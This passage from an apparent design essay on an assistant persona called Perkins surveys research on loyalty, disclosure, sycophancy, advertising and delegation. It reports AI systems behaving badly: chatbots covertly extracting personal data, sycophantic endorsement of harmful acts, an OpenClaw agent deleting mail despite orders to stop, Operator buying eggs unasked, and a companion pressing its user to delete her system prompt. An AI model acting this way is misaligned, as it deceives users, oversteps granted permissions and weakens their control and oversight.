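Aguirre and colleagues don't think a notice about conflicts of interest is enough. Companies tend to put such notices in terms of use that few people read, and when the law requires them to be displayed prominently, they become so common that people dismiss them. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, add a reason specific to agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. Users often never see the options an agent passed over, so knowing that a conflict exists doesn't help them judge a particular choice.

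The main objection comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks a perfectly loyal assistant could harm everyone else. In his example, a man has promised to spend the same evening with his wife, for their twentieth anniversary, and with a secretary-general who is flying in. His assistant delays the secretary-general's plane, which serves the man at the expense of everyone on board. Russell proposes that the assistant weigh the consequences for everybody.

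Aguirre and colleagues reply that true loyalty includes the user's own values and manners. Most people wouldn't delay a plane to save a dinner, so an assistant that knows its user wouldn't either. As they admit, this works for considerate users but not for selfish ones. They also suggest a minimum weight for other people's interests and some hard ethical limits. These additions are sensible, but a limit that holds against the user's wishes isn't a form of loyalty to the user, so Russell seems right that loyalty alone isn't enough.

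"Best interest" is also hard to define. A user may want to save money and also to impress a client, and Perkins can't book one restaurant that does both. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the law could treat clear disloyalty, such as a worse choice that earns the developer a kickback, separately from cases where the user's interests are vague. Clear disloyalty is also much easier to test, because the tester doesn't have to define the user's best interest. In *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, Greenwood imagines a man called Bob who asks his agent for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. A tester could give an agent 200 requests like Bob's twice, once with information about which manufacturers pay the developer and once without it. If the first suggestion changed in 60 of them, and far fewer changed when the tester repeated the requests unchanged, then payments were influencing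 the advice.

Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, especially in fields such as health and finance. The duty would fall on companies because software can't be sued and has no money to pay damages. A company would have to disclose payments and avoid steering users towards its partners in ways that materially harm those users. It would also need users' consent to use their data for anything beyond the task and to take certain high-stakes actions.

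Their main example is Amazon, which in May 2026 combined its shopping features in an agent called Alexa for Shopping. The agent draws on a customer's shopping history, preferences and audio data. Genasci Smith and colleagues object that customers don't learn how it weighs Amazon's own products against others. They don't show that its recommendations are worse, but the crew of the *Enterprise* never had to wonder whether the computer that inspired Alexa profited from what they chose.

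### What people told ELIZA

People have disclosed personal information to chatbots for as long as chatbots have existed. ELIZA, one of the first chatbots, already had a persona borrowed from fiction. Joseph Weizenbaum named it after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in George Bernard Shaw's play *Pygmalion* who learns to talk like a duchess. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist.

Weizenbaum described people's reactions to his program ELIZA in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested storing people's conversations with ELIZA so that he could look through them, people accused him of proposing to spy on their most intimate thoughts.

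These anecdotes come from a man who had become alarmed by his own program, and they don't show how common such reactions were. The second is still useful because ELIZA's users seem to have assumed their conversations were confidential, although the program gave no such assurance. They may have assumed this because therapists keep secrets or because nobody else was in the room.

### Why people confide in machines

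Youngme Moon's *Intimate Exchanges* (2000) tested one explanation, that people confide in those who confide in them, even when the other party is a computer. In her experiments, a computer interviewed people about themselves. It asked some of them plain questions, but gave others some information about itself first. For example, it said it could run at up to 266 MHz but rarely reached its full potential because most users never needed that speed. It then asked about the person's biggest disappointment in life.

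Moon found that people gave more intimate answers when the computer had first "disclosed" something about itself. They also did so when the questions began casually and gradually became more personal, as they do between strangers. The computer was obviously a machine, and what it disclosed was close to a list of technical specifications. Moon's work belongs to the same tradition as the experiment on politeness to computers, which didn't replicate with modern users, so the size of her effect may be out of date.

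In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas and colleagues tested a different explanation, that people speak more freely when they think nobody will judge them. In the study, 239 people had a health interview with Ellie, a virtual woman on a screen. Some believed that Ellie was fully automated, and others that a person was operating her from another room. The researchers separately varied who was really in control, so that they could isolate the effect of the belief.

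Participants who believed Ellie was automated reported less fear of disclosure and made less effort to create a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. Much of this evidence concerns how willing people were to talk, and counting the facts they revealed would have measured disclosure more directly.

Language models have made Moon's technique much more flexible. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots with different secret instructions. Some chatbots were ordinary, and the rest tried to extract personal information by asking for it directly, offering something useful in return, or building a relationship. The relationship-building version showed sympathy, told stories about other people's experiences, avoided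 judging and assured users of confidentiality.

Taken together, the chatbots designed to extract personal information collected significantly more of it than the ordinary ones. Building a relationship was the most effective strategy, and it also raised the least concern about privacy. Direct questions made it clearer what the chatbot was trying to collect. The experiment tested sympathy, stories and assurances only in combination, so it can't show how much each contributed.

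### Two findings that seem to conflict

People open up because the listener is only a machine, according to Lucas, or because the machine behaves like a friend, according to Moon and Zhan. If both are right, making Perkins more human could increase disclosure or reduce it.

The conflict mostly disappears once the two variables are separate. Lucas's participants all saw the same human-like face, and what varied was whether they thought a person was behind it. In Moon's and Zhan's experiments everyone was talking to a machine, and what varied was its manner. Combining the two gives four situations:

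| | No person seems to be listening | A person may be listening |
|---|---|---|
| Plain manner | Little to fear, but no special reason to confide | Something to fear and no reason to confide |
| Friendly manner | Little to fear and a reason to confide | A reason to confide, but the listener may judge |

If the two effects add up, people will disclose most in the bottom left cell, to a machine that acts like a friend and has no person behind it. Samantha fits this description, at least until Theodore learns how many other people she is talking to. No experiment covered here varied both factors together with a modern assistant, so the prediction is untested.

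Interviews offer some support. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 people who spent more than three hours a week with either ChatGPT or the companion chatbot Replika, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Users of both products liked human qualities such as emotional resonance, but also constant availability and endless tolerance, which no friend can offer. Some used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant and Replika as a writing assistant. The maker of a mail assistant therefore can't assume that people will only tell it about mail.

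The belief that nobody is listening needs the most scrutiny in a commercial product. Perkins won't repeat what users tell it, but its maker stores the messages, employees might read some of them to fix faults, and a court could order the company to hand them over. People who relax because a machine can't judge them may forget that humans could read their messages later.

Disclosure isn't harmful in itself. A doctor needs truthful answers, and Perkins will schedule meetings better if its user mentions having chemotherapy on Thursdays. Aguirre and colleagues describe a virtuous circle in which people trust a loyal assistant, tell it more, and get better help. A disloyal assistant with the same manners can start the same circle, but the extra information then helps whoever pays its maker.

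### A chatbot with hidden goals

Users may also fail to notice that a chatbot is steering the conversation. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults spent a month talking with Day, a companion chatbot the researchers had built. Day had goals for each conversation that participants didn't know about at first. Its strategies included repeatedly asking how something had made the person feel, and saying it was bored and changing the subject. After about 75 hours of conversation in total, the researchers interviewed participants and showed them Day's instructions and the profiles it had built of them.

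Persistent questions made Day seem more intentional, and some participants felt pushed. Learning about its strategies empowered some people, while others no longer enjoyed talking to it once they felt they had seen how it worked. Yun and colleagues recommend making such information available on request, so that users can find out what a chatbot remembers and is trying to do without having every conversation interrupted. This seems reasonable for a companion's choice of topics, but it wouldn't justify hiding payments, because users won't ask about a commission they don't suspect.

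### Agreement that looks like loyalty

A persona can seem loyal simply by taking the user's side, even at the expense of good advice. This habit is called sycophancy, and it can get worse when developers train a model to sound warm. In *Iron Man*, JARVIS warns Stark about the ice forming on his suit when Stark would rather keep climbing, whereas a sycophantic assistant would have praised his ambition.

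Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Another language model classified the replies, after checks against human raters:

| Material | Items | Humans endorsed the action | Models endorsed it, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% more than humans |
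| Reddit posts whose authors readers had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | No figure given | 47% |

The abstract gives the overall gap as 49%. This looks like an average in percentage points, since it is close to the mean of the three results and a ratio can't be calculated when humans score zero. The zero comes from how the researchers chose the posts.

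The rates for the first and last rows also leave out replies that took no clear position. For the harmful statements, the median model had 1,432 replies that counted, and 47% of those is about 670, or roughly one in ten of all the statements. That is still a lot of encouragement for people considering harmful acts such as forging a signature.

Three experiments then tested what such replies do to people. In the first two, participants imagined being in the wrong in one of four disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, and the second varied whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how far agreement moved the average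 answer on seven-point scales:

| Outcome | Reply in two styles (804 people) | Reply from "person" or "AI" (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or repair things | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

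The live chat is closest to real use and had the smallest effects. Willingness to repair the conflict was about 10% lower, and likelihood of returning was about 13% higher. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an agreeable one.

Trust in the adviser's integrity, which is close to what Gabriel and colleagues call alignment trust, rose for the adviser that gave worse advice. Participants often called the agreeable models "objective" or "honest". Therefore, asking users whether Perkins is on their side will not show whether it is.

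The human-like style made no clear difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. People trusted the reply more when they thought a person had written it, but it changed their judgement no more than the same reply attributed to an AI. So the maker has to change what the assistant says about the user's behaviour. Making a sycophantic butler persona sound less human, or labelling it as an AI, wouldn't solve the problem.

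The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues explain that people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The experiments also measured what people intended to do after one conversation, not whether they apologised or came back.

Aguirre recommends that an assistant's income depend on people using it, for instance through a subscription or the price of a phone, and not on what it does. That removes the reason to favour one hotel over another. But a company that relies on subscriptions still gains when users come back, and agreeing with them appears to help, if the result on returning holds up. A reviewer should therefore check a paid assistant for flattery as carefully as a free one for hidden commissions.

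One way to check Perkins's loyalty is to describe the same dispute to it twice, once from each side. If Perkins tells the tenant that withholding the rent was reasonable, and tells the landlord that changing the locks was reasonable too, it simply sides with whoever is typing.

### When a familiar persona disappears

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model, GPT-5. Many users complained, some in the language of grief. Manoli and colleagues recount that OpenAI temporarily restored the old model and tried to make the new one "warmer and friendlier". OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

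Sam Altman greeted GPT-4o's launch with the title of *Her*. The comparison turned out to fit better than he probably intended, because users eventually lost both GPT-4o and Samantha, the film's AI. However, Samantha chose to leave, while OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o as a product decision.

The distress doesn't show that users thought the model was a person. Manoli's participants formed deep attachments while denying that chatbots had "real" human qualities. The distress also doesn't show that the model was good for its users. GPT-4o was one of the 11 models in the sycophancy study, and some users may have missed having a model that agreed with them. Others had probably lost a writing partner whose habits they knew. We can't tell these reasons apart from complaints on social media, or know how many people had each one.

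Gabriel and colleagues distinguish emotional dependence from material dependence, where leaving would cause practical problems. In their example, a visually impaired person turns down a public assistance programme because an assistant already helps them find their way around the city. If the company then withdraws the assistant, the person is left with neither form of help. They also discuss Replika, whose maker discontinued some features in early 2023, dismaying users who relied on it for companionship. They argue that a developer whose product meets such needs has a duty to reduce the harm of ending the service.

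For Perkins, that could mean several months' notice before a change of voice or model, a way to export notes and settings, and a period in which users can switch between the old and new versions. A maker who can't promise this shouldn't let the butler say "I'll always be here for you", because that is a claim about the company's plans, which may not extend beyond next year.

### Advertising in assistants

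In 2024 the assistant that favours hotels that pay was a hypothetical example, but advertising has since become a normal way to fund assistants. In October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that the ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers, a little over eight months after they began. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) reports that the ads appear on the free and low-cost tiers, so people who pay for a subscription may still see them.

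Google is moving in the same direction. In October, it announced that ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, would reach ten more markets, according to *Google's ad growth slows to 10.5%* (Rijo, 2026). In December, *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026) described plans to use conversations to identify when someone might want to buy something. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, which contains the warning about the holiday-booking assistant, was written mostly by people who worked at Google.

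When OpenAI announced plans for ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised that they would not influence answers and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers. If it keeps those promises, an ad near an answer is less of a conflict of interest than Perkins's restaurant list, where payment changes the recommendation itself.

The conversation still influences which ad a user sees. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system in which a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns, and an auction then decides which ad appears. An advertiser can therefore benefit from the conversation without reading it. If someone confides over ten messages that they can't sleep, those messages are also evidence of what they might buy.

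Newer ad formats bring the advertiser closer to the persona. *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced that OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents in September. Users who click on an ad can chat with an agent sponsored by a business. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image.

People in a shop can usually tell that they are talking to a salesperson. If the sponsored agent has the same fluent, friendly manner as the assistant, some users may trust it because they trust the assistant. None of these announcements shows whether this happens. A company could find out by interrupting users halfway through such a conversation and asking, "Who does this agent work for?"

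### Four things to check

Perkins's maker can check most of this before launch without recruiting a single participant.

**Who receives the data.** The privacy policy lists who may receive a user's data. An engineer can find out who actually receives it, for example by planting a harmless invented fact in a test account, such as an allergy to quince, and checking where it turns up. It might appear in a supplier's logs, in the tool that employees use to investigate faults, or in a category that advertisers can buy. Users may not have expected what they disclosed to reach these places.

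The maker should list every source of income and note what Perkins could do to increase it. Subscription income grows when users stay, so Perkins could increase it by flattering them. Commissions grow when users book restaurants that pay, even if another restaurant would suit them better. Testing Perkins with and without payment information shows whether commissions affect its recommendations. If they do, the simplest remedy is to remove payments from the ranking. If payments stay in the ranking, the maker should display "This restaurant pays us" beside the suggestion.

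**Memory.** Perkins, the butler persona, may keep details that users have forgotten sharing. Users should be able to see, correct and delete what it has stored. Asking it "What do you know about me?" is a poor check, because a model can leave things out or make them up. The maker should compare the list shown to users with the database. It should also delete a stored detail, such as the quince allergy, and search for it a month later, including in suppliers' records.

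**Whether the words imply confidentiality.** Discretion is part of a butler's job, so the persona hints at it before Perkins says anything. Its scripted lines and sample conversations may go further:

| What Perkins might say | What a user could reasonably conclude | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| "Just between us, sir." | Nobody else can read this | No access for employees, suppliers or advertisers |
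| "I've already forgotten it." | The message is gone | Deletion from the memory, the logs and the backups |
| "You can tell me anything." | Telling it is safe | Little that a maker can promise |
| "I won't mention it in your replies." | It will stay out of outgoing mail | A tested filter on drafts |

The last line makes the narrowest promise, and the only one Perkins could easily keep. Removing the others from the script isn't enough, because a model playing a discreet butler may well improvise them. So the maker should send the model several hundred messages that begin with something like "Can you keep a secret?" and count the replies that promise more than the company does.

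The maker can test what users believe by showing one group the butler, Perkins, and another the plain version, then asking each person to name everyone who could read a message they have just typed. If the butler's group names fewer of the real recipients, the persona is making users overlook them, even if every word in the script is true. Perkins could then mention those recipients when somebody starts to type about a diagnosis or a divorce, by saying, "I keep a note of this, and my maker's staff can read it if something goes wrong."

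## Matching the persona to the agent's authority to act

If Perkins invents a flight number in a summary, the user can check it against the ticket, unless Perkins has already sent it to a client before the user sees it. The maker of an agent therefore has to decide what it may do alone, as well as how it sounds. Perkins can accept invitations by itself but needs approval to send other replies. Suppose its maker now wants it to send mail, delete messages and pay bills. The butler persona might affect how much of this authority users hand over, and how closely they watch what Perkins does with it.

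### The permissions each character suggests

In *Her*, Samantha picks out the best of Theodore's letters and sends them to a publisher without asking him. He is delighted when the publisher accepts them. A real agent that posted its user's private letters to a stranger would get a different reception, but the scene makes the permission seem natural. Other characters suggest other permissions:

| Character | How it acts in the story | Permissions that might seem natural | Mistake a user could make |
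|---|---|---|---|
| JARVIS | Runs the house and suits, and often anticipates what Stark wants | Access to everything, and freedom to act unasked | Grants more than the agent can handle |
| Samantha | Reads private mail and acts on her own idea of what is good for Theodore | Freedom to contact other people | Forgets that strangers receive the results |
| Star Trek computer | Waits for a command, then carries it out | Action on request only | Gives a vague command and expects an exact result |
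| HAL | Controls the ship and overrides its crew | As few as possible, and an off switch | Refuses harmless help |

The last two columns are guesses based on the plots. Nobody seems to have measured which permissions people give an agent modelled on JARVIS, so the evidence has to come from agents with other personas or no particular persona.

### A car called Iris

In the best-known experiment on handing control to a machine with a persona, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (*The Mind in the Machine*) randomly assigned 100 people to one of three cars in a driving simulator. The first car was ordinary, the second could control its own steering and speed, and the third could do the same but also had a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. Iris spoke much the same script that the experimenter read to people in the second car, so both groups received the same information.

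Participants drove for about six minutes and rated the car. On a second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit them in an accident that Waytz and colleagues had made almost impossible to avoid. The researchers counted staying calm as trust, and measured it by recording how much each driver's heart rate rose and having students watch the videos and rate how startled each driver looked.

Overall trust was about half a standard deviation higher with the self-driving car named Iris than with the unnamed one (d = 0.48). The clearest difference was in how calm people stayed (d = 0.68), while their questionnaire answers about trust did not clearly differ (p = .14). People also blamed Iris and the company behind it less for the crash (d = 0.44).

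This supports the link from persona cue to trust, although it's unclear whether the name, the gender or the voice was responsible. It is much weaker evidence about authority, because staying calm in a crash doesn't show willingness to give a car more control, and the only question about giving up control was part of the questionnaire that showed no clear difference. Time spent looking away from the road could have measured reliance directly, but people in both self-driving cars looked away less than 3% of the time.

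The result on blame might matter more for an agent. The other driver had caused the crash, so excusing Iris was reasonable. The experiment didn't test whether people also excuse a likeable agent for its own mistakes. If they do, a user might leave Perkins's permission to send mail switched on after Perkins has written to the wrong client.

### From trust to delegation

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks that an agent might do for them, with each person judging nine. People who trusted the agent more with a task also wanted it to do more of that task by itself. This finding and the result for Iris do not together show that a name and a voice lead to more delegation, because the survey was correlational, the agents were imaginary, and none of them had a persona. Many respondents also wanted the agent to do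 most of the work while they kept the final say.

People who have used an agent seem to decide task by task. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. In one task it drafted and sent an email to a professor. In another, with higher stakes, it worked out which version of an assignment to submit, but left the submitting to the student. Average ratings, from 1 to 5, were:

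| Task | Trust | Wanting the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the email | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Checking the assignment | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that OpenClaw had sent the email without showing it to them. One admitted telling it to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", regret that the agent acted without approval, even if it did the job well.

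The email task was also rated the least successful (3.70, compared with at least 4.30 for the others), so the weaker result may explain part of the drop in trust. But quality alone doesn't easily explain the demand for approval. If people judge each action separately, a persona may influence their general opinion of an agent more than the permissions they give it.

### Companions that wake by themselves

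The closest evidence on personas and permissions comes from *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026), which draws on interviews with ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions. The companions had memory, tools and timers that activated them when nobody was there. Nine of the women described their companion as a romantic partner.

They knew how the system worked and still felt that the companion made its own choices. One of them had mentioned in passing a school she regretted not attending. After a scheduled wake-up, her companion searched the school's website, which moved her. She said that "waking him up was programmed" but that what he did next was "something he decided at that moment". An agent can give this impression without tools. One participant in the month-long study by Yun and colleagues said that Day, which could only chat, had "a mind of its own".

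This impression affected what some of the women allowed their companions to do. The same participant went to great trouble to connect an email tool so that her companion could write to pen pals, and she liked the idea of not reading his letters. Not reading them removes a check on messages to real people, even though it would be good manners towards a partner. Another deleted much of her system prompt at her companion's "strong suggestion", because he found it too controlling. Some women still set limits. One woman's companion has to ask before paying for a takeaway, and another's has had read-only access since it damaged files on her computer.

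Feng and colleagues interviewed ten people from one social media platform. They did not verify what these people said or interview users of agents without a persona. The interviews show that a persona can be a factor in decisions about permissions, but not how often it is.

Feng and colleagues also read the code of 12 open-source projects, mainly companions and ordinary assistants. Both kinds used the same timers and memory. Safety depended on whether the program enforced a limit or the developer had only written it into the model's instructions. One assistant's code holds back notifications during quiet hours, regardless of what the model outputs. One companion add-on, by contrast, sends anything the model writes unless the model outputs a special marker for silence.

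Users can't tell these designs apart by talking to the assistant. If Perkins says, "I shall await your word, sir", it may be unable to act without approval, or it may only have been instructed not to. Feng and colleagues therefore want users to be able to inspect and enforce such settings. They also warn that when people see an action as the agent's own decision, they may overlook the developer who set the timer and the defaults.

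### Two agents that went too far

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to suggest which messages in her inbox to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It began deleting messages anyway. She told it three times from her phone to stop, and when it carried on she ran to the computer. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that it deleted the whole inbox, though the commands in Yue's screenshot cover only older mail that wasn't on a list to keep.

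The arrangement had worked for weeks in a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to condense its record of the conversation, which removed her instruction to wait.

A year earlier, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent with its own web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. In his column, reprinted in the NZ Herald, he says he walked away and then got an alert from his credit card app. Operator had bought eggs for $13.19, and fees and a tip brought the bill to $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator should have asked before buying them.

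Three things went wrong in each case:

| | The inbox | The eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Model or agent software | Lost the instruction to wait and ignored orders to stop | Turned a search into a purchase and skipped the confirmation |
| Permissions | Could delete mail without any technical check | Could use the cards saved in his shopping accounts |
| User's expectation | Weeks of success in a small inbox would carry over to a large one | A request to find eggs wouldn't end in buying them |

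OpenAI had some warning about the skipped confirmation. According to its *Operator System Card* (2025), in tests before the launch the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. For the next model, OpenAI reported 94%, and 100% for the financial transactions in its tests. That is an improvement, but a payment system that blocks any purchase without the user's approval works even when the model fails to ask.

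*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that an agent can respect every permission and still do something its user didn't want. Fowler had logged Operator in to the shops himself, so stronger passwords wouldn't have stopped it from buying the eggs.

Neither case gives a reason to blame a persona. Yue called hers a "rookie mistake", and the success in the test inbox is enough to explain her confidence. The agent with an obvious persona in Goldman's article pleased its owner, Peter Diamandis. He calls it Skippy, describes it as "cheerfully sarcastic and absurdly capable", and felt as if his best friend had disappeared when it went offline for six hours. The name and manner match an alien AI in Craig Alanson's *Expeditionary Force* novels, though Goldman mentions no connection. Diamandis may have been lucky, or he may have given Skippy safer jobs. Two anecdotes can't show whether Skippy's charm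 made Diamandis less careful.

### Two errors a month

Suppose Perkins takes 200 actions a month and gets 1% wrong. Perkins will then make two errors a month on average, though about 13% of months will have none (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

Suppose also that 180 of the actions are easy to undo, such as filing a newsletter, and 20 are not, such as sending a reply or paying a bill. A mistake of the first kind costs the user $2 worth of time, and one of the second kind costs $100 on average. If Perkins never asks for confirmation, the expected monthly loss is:

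(180 × 0.01 × $2) + (20 × 0.01 × $100) = $3.60 + $20.00 = $23.60

The irreversible actions make up a tenth of the total but cause 85% of the loss. If Perkins asks before those 20 and the user catches 90% of the mistakes, the loss falls to $5.60. Asking before all 200 would reduce it to $2.36. The extra 180 prompts would save $3.24, or less than two cents each, and take half an hour at ten seconds a prompt.

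These costs are invented, but OpenAI counted real mistakes in January 2025. An early version of Operator without safeguards made 13 errors in 100 typical tasks. Eight were easy to reverse within minutes. The other five, which OpenAI classed as irreversible or possibly severe, included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The rate doesn't transfer to Perkins because newer agents probably make fewer mistakes and a task usually involves several actions.

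The medication reminder shows that it isn't enough to sort actions by whether software can undo them. A user can correct a wrong date in seconds, but this only helps if they notice it before missing the dose. Perkins's maker should ask how long a mistake is likely to go unnoticed and what will have happened by then. In this example, an irreversible error would occur only about once every five months, so users would have even longer to stop checking than they do with missed urgent messages.

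### Prompts that nobody reads

The calculation depended on people reading the prompts. OpenAI made a similar assumption when it estimated that safeguards, mainly confirmations, had cut Operator's risk by about 90%. In a separate test, the model produced a confirmation prompt only 92% of the time, so the estimate allows for very few users who click "yes" without looking.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of the company's coding agent. Partway through, Anthropic replaced one ordinary permission request on screen with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own files, so they had less reason to be careful than Perkins's users would. Anthropic was also using the result to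 justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check. But even if the rejection rate were several times higher, permission prompts would be poor protection.

The table applies three assumptions about attention to the same 200 actions:

| Perkins asks before | Prompts a month | Loss if users always catch 90% | Loss if they catch 90% with 20 prompts but 30% with 200 | Loss if they catch 17% with 20 prompts and 5% with 200 |
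|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | $23.60 | $23.60 | $23.60 |
| Irreversible actions | 20 | $5.60 | $5.60 | $20.20 |
| Every action | 200 | $2.36 | $16.52 | $22.42 |

Having the agent ask about everything is safest only while users stay alert. Once they catch fewer than about 76% of mistakes, they would lose less if they got only 20 prompts and gave each one their full attention. If they are as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, neither policy helps much.

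Prompts also wear people out. In the interviews for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), one participant preferred doing a job alone to checking an agent's every step. Others stop checking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these reports, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action, for instance by showing a command but not which files it would change.

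Letting people set rules in advance has been disappointing so far. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some were asked to approve each action individually. Others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

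The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of unwanted actions that were blocked also fell by 20 percentage points. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. About 60% of the unwanted actions (148) went ahead under the rules, and a person had approved 133 of them. Fewer prompts therefore don't guarantee closer attention, and the 90% in the second column of losses is only a hope.

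The wording of approval requests may matter as much as their number. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, according to Anthropic. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but people evidently read the plans. A butler persona would naturally ask "Shall I see to it, sir?", which is charming but leaves out everything the user needs to know. "Send this to all 140 people in the company?" would be much harder to approve by habit.

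### Authority in character

Perkins's maker could write down each permission beside the mechanism that enforces it and a line the butler can truthfully say:

| Action | What Perkins may do | What enforces the limit | Line that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| File a message | Act alone | An undo button | "I've filed 14 newsletters." |
| Delete a message | Move it to the trash | No access to permanent deletion | "You can recover it for 30 days." |
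| Accept an invitation | Act alone for colleagues, ask for anyone else | A list of colleagues' addresses | "Dinner with the Okafors on Friday. Shall I accept?" |
| Send a reply | Ask, showing the text and recipients | The mail server requires the user's click | "This will go to Ms Okafor and 139 others." |
| Pay a bill | Ask, showing the amount and payee | The payment service requires approval | "$240 to the plumber. Shall I pay?" |

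The assistant can truthfully say "Consider it done" only for the first two rows. Asking permission still fits the persona, since a good butler asks before spending his employer's money. But he shouldn't lobby for more authority. The woman who deleted her system prompt did so because her companion urged her to, and a line such as "I could do so much more if you trusted me with the bank account, sir" would put the same pressure on someone who only wanted help with their mail.

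It is still unknown whether the butler persona changes what people permit. Yan's simulated day would be a good way to test this, with some participants given the butler and others a plain agent. The comparison would show whether the butler's group sets more rules to "allow" or approves more unwanted actions.

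## Choosing safeguards and meeting the rules

Perkins's maker could avoid some of these problems by dropping the butler persona and either offering the same software as a plain, unnamed tool or letting each user choose how it talks. If the butler stays, the assistant needs safeguards. Researchers have tested several on people, but none of the trials used a fictional character. They cover the end of the causal chain, where what an assistant displays affects whether people accept its answers.

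### A butler, a tool or a setting

In 1993, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman complained of a "Humpty Dumpty syndrome", his term for language that gives machines human qualities, as Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky recount in *HumT DumT* (2025). He thought such language could mislead and confuse users and undermine their sense of their own humanity. His advice included not letting a program call itself "I" and avoiding verbs such as "know" and "think". For a welcome screen, he preferred "This is a multiple choice exercise" to "Hi! I am going to ask you some questions."

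In a 1997 debate with Pattie Maes of MIT, Shneiderman argued that people need software they can understand, predict and control. Maes replied that people have too much to do and need software that acts on its own initiative, but she added that it doesn't have to look or sound like a person. Perkins could therefore drop its butler persona and keep all its permissions.

Some designers think fictional characters are too useful to give up. *We can’t erase our pop culture perceptions of AI*, by the design studio ustwo, describes asking a test group to sort film AIs from "more negative" to "more positive" and explain their choices. The group rated HAL and the Terminator as negative, C-3PO as positive and Samantha as borderline. Their explanations let the designers discuss tone, power and boundaries with people who had no technical vocabulary for them.

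Discussing fictional AIs is a sensible way to start a conversation with users, but it measures which characters people like. HAL's presence throughout the ship frightened the group, while JARVIS's control of Tony Stark's house seemed helpful, even though both characters can watch and operate nearly everything around them. If a pleasant manner makes that much power acceptable in a film, it might do the same for a product, which is a good reason for a reviewer to check the product's permissions before trying its persona.

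The evidence on reliance doesn't clearly favour either side. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, calling language models tools raised people's trust in them, so a plain description is not a safeguard in itself. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people over four weeks of conversations. AI that sought a relationship with its users made them feel about 10 percentage points more understood and 6 points more distressed at the thought of separation, but raised their reported reliance by only 2.7 points. The reliance measure included acting on the AI's advice, and it didn't separate good advice from bad. Reported reliance varied more with topic. It was 7 points higher in emotional conversations than in political ones in the first week and 10 points higher in the fourth.

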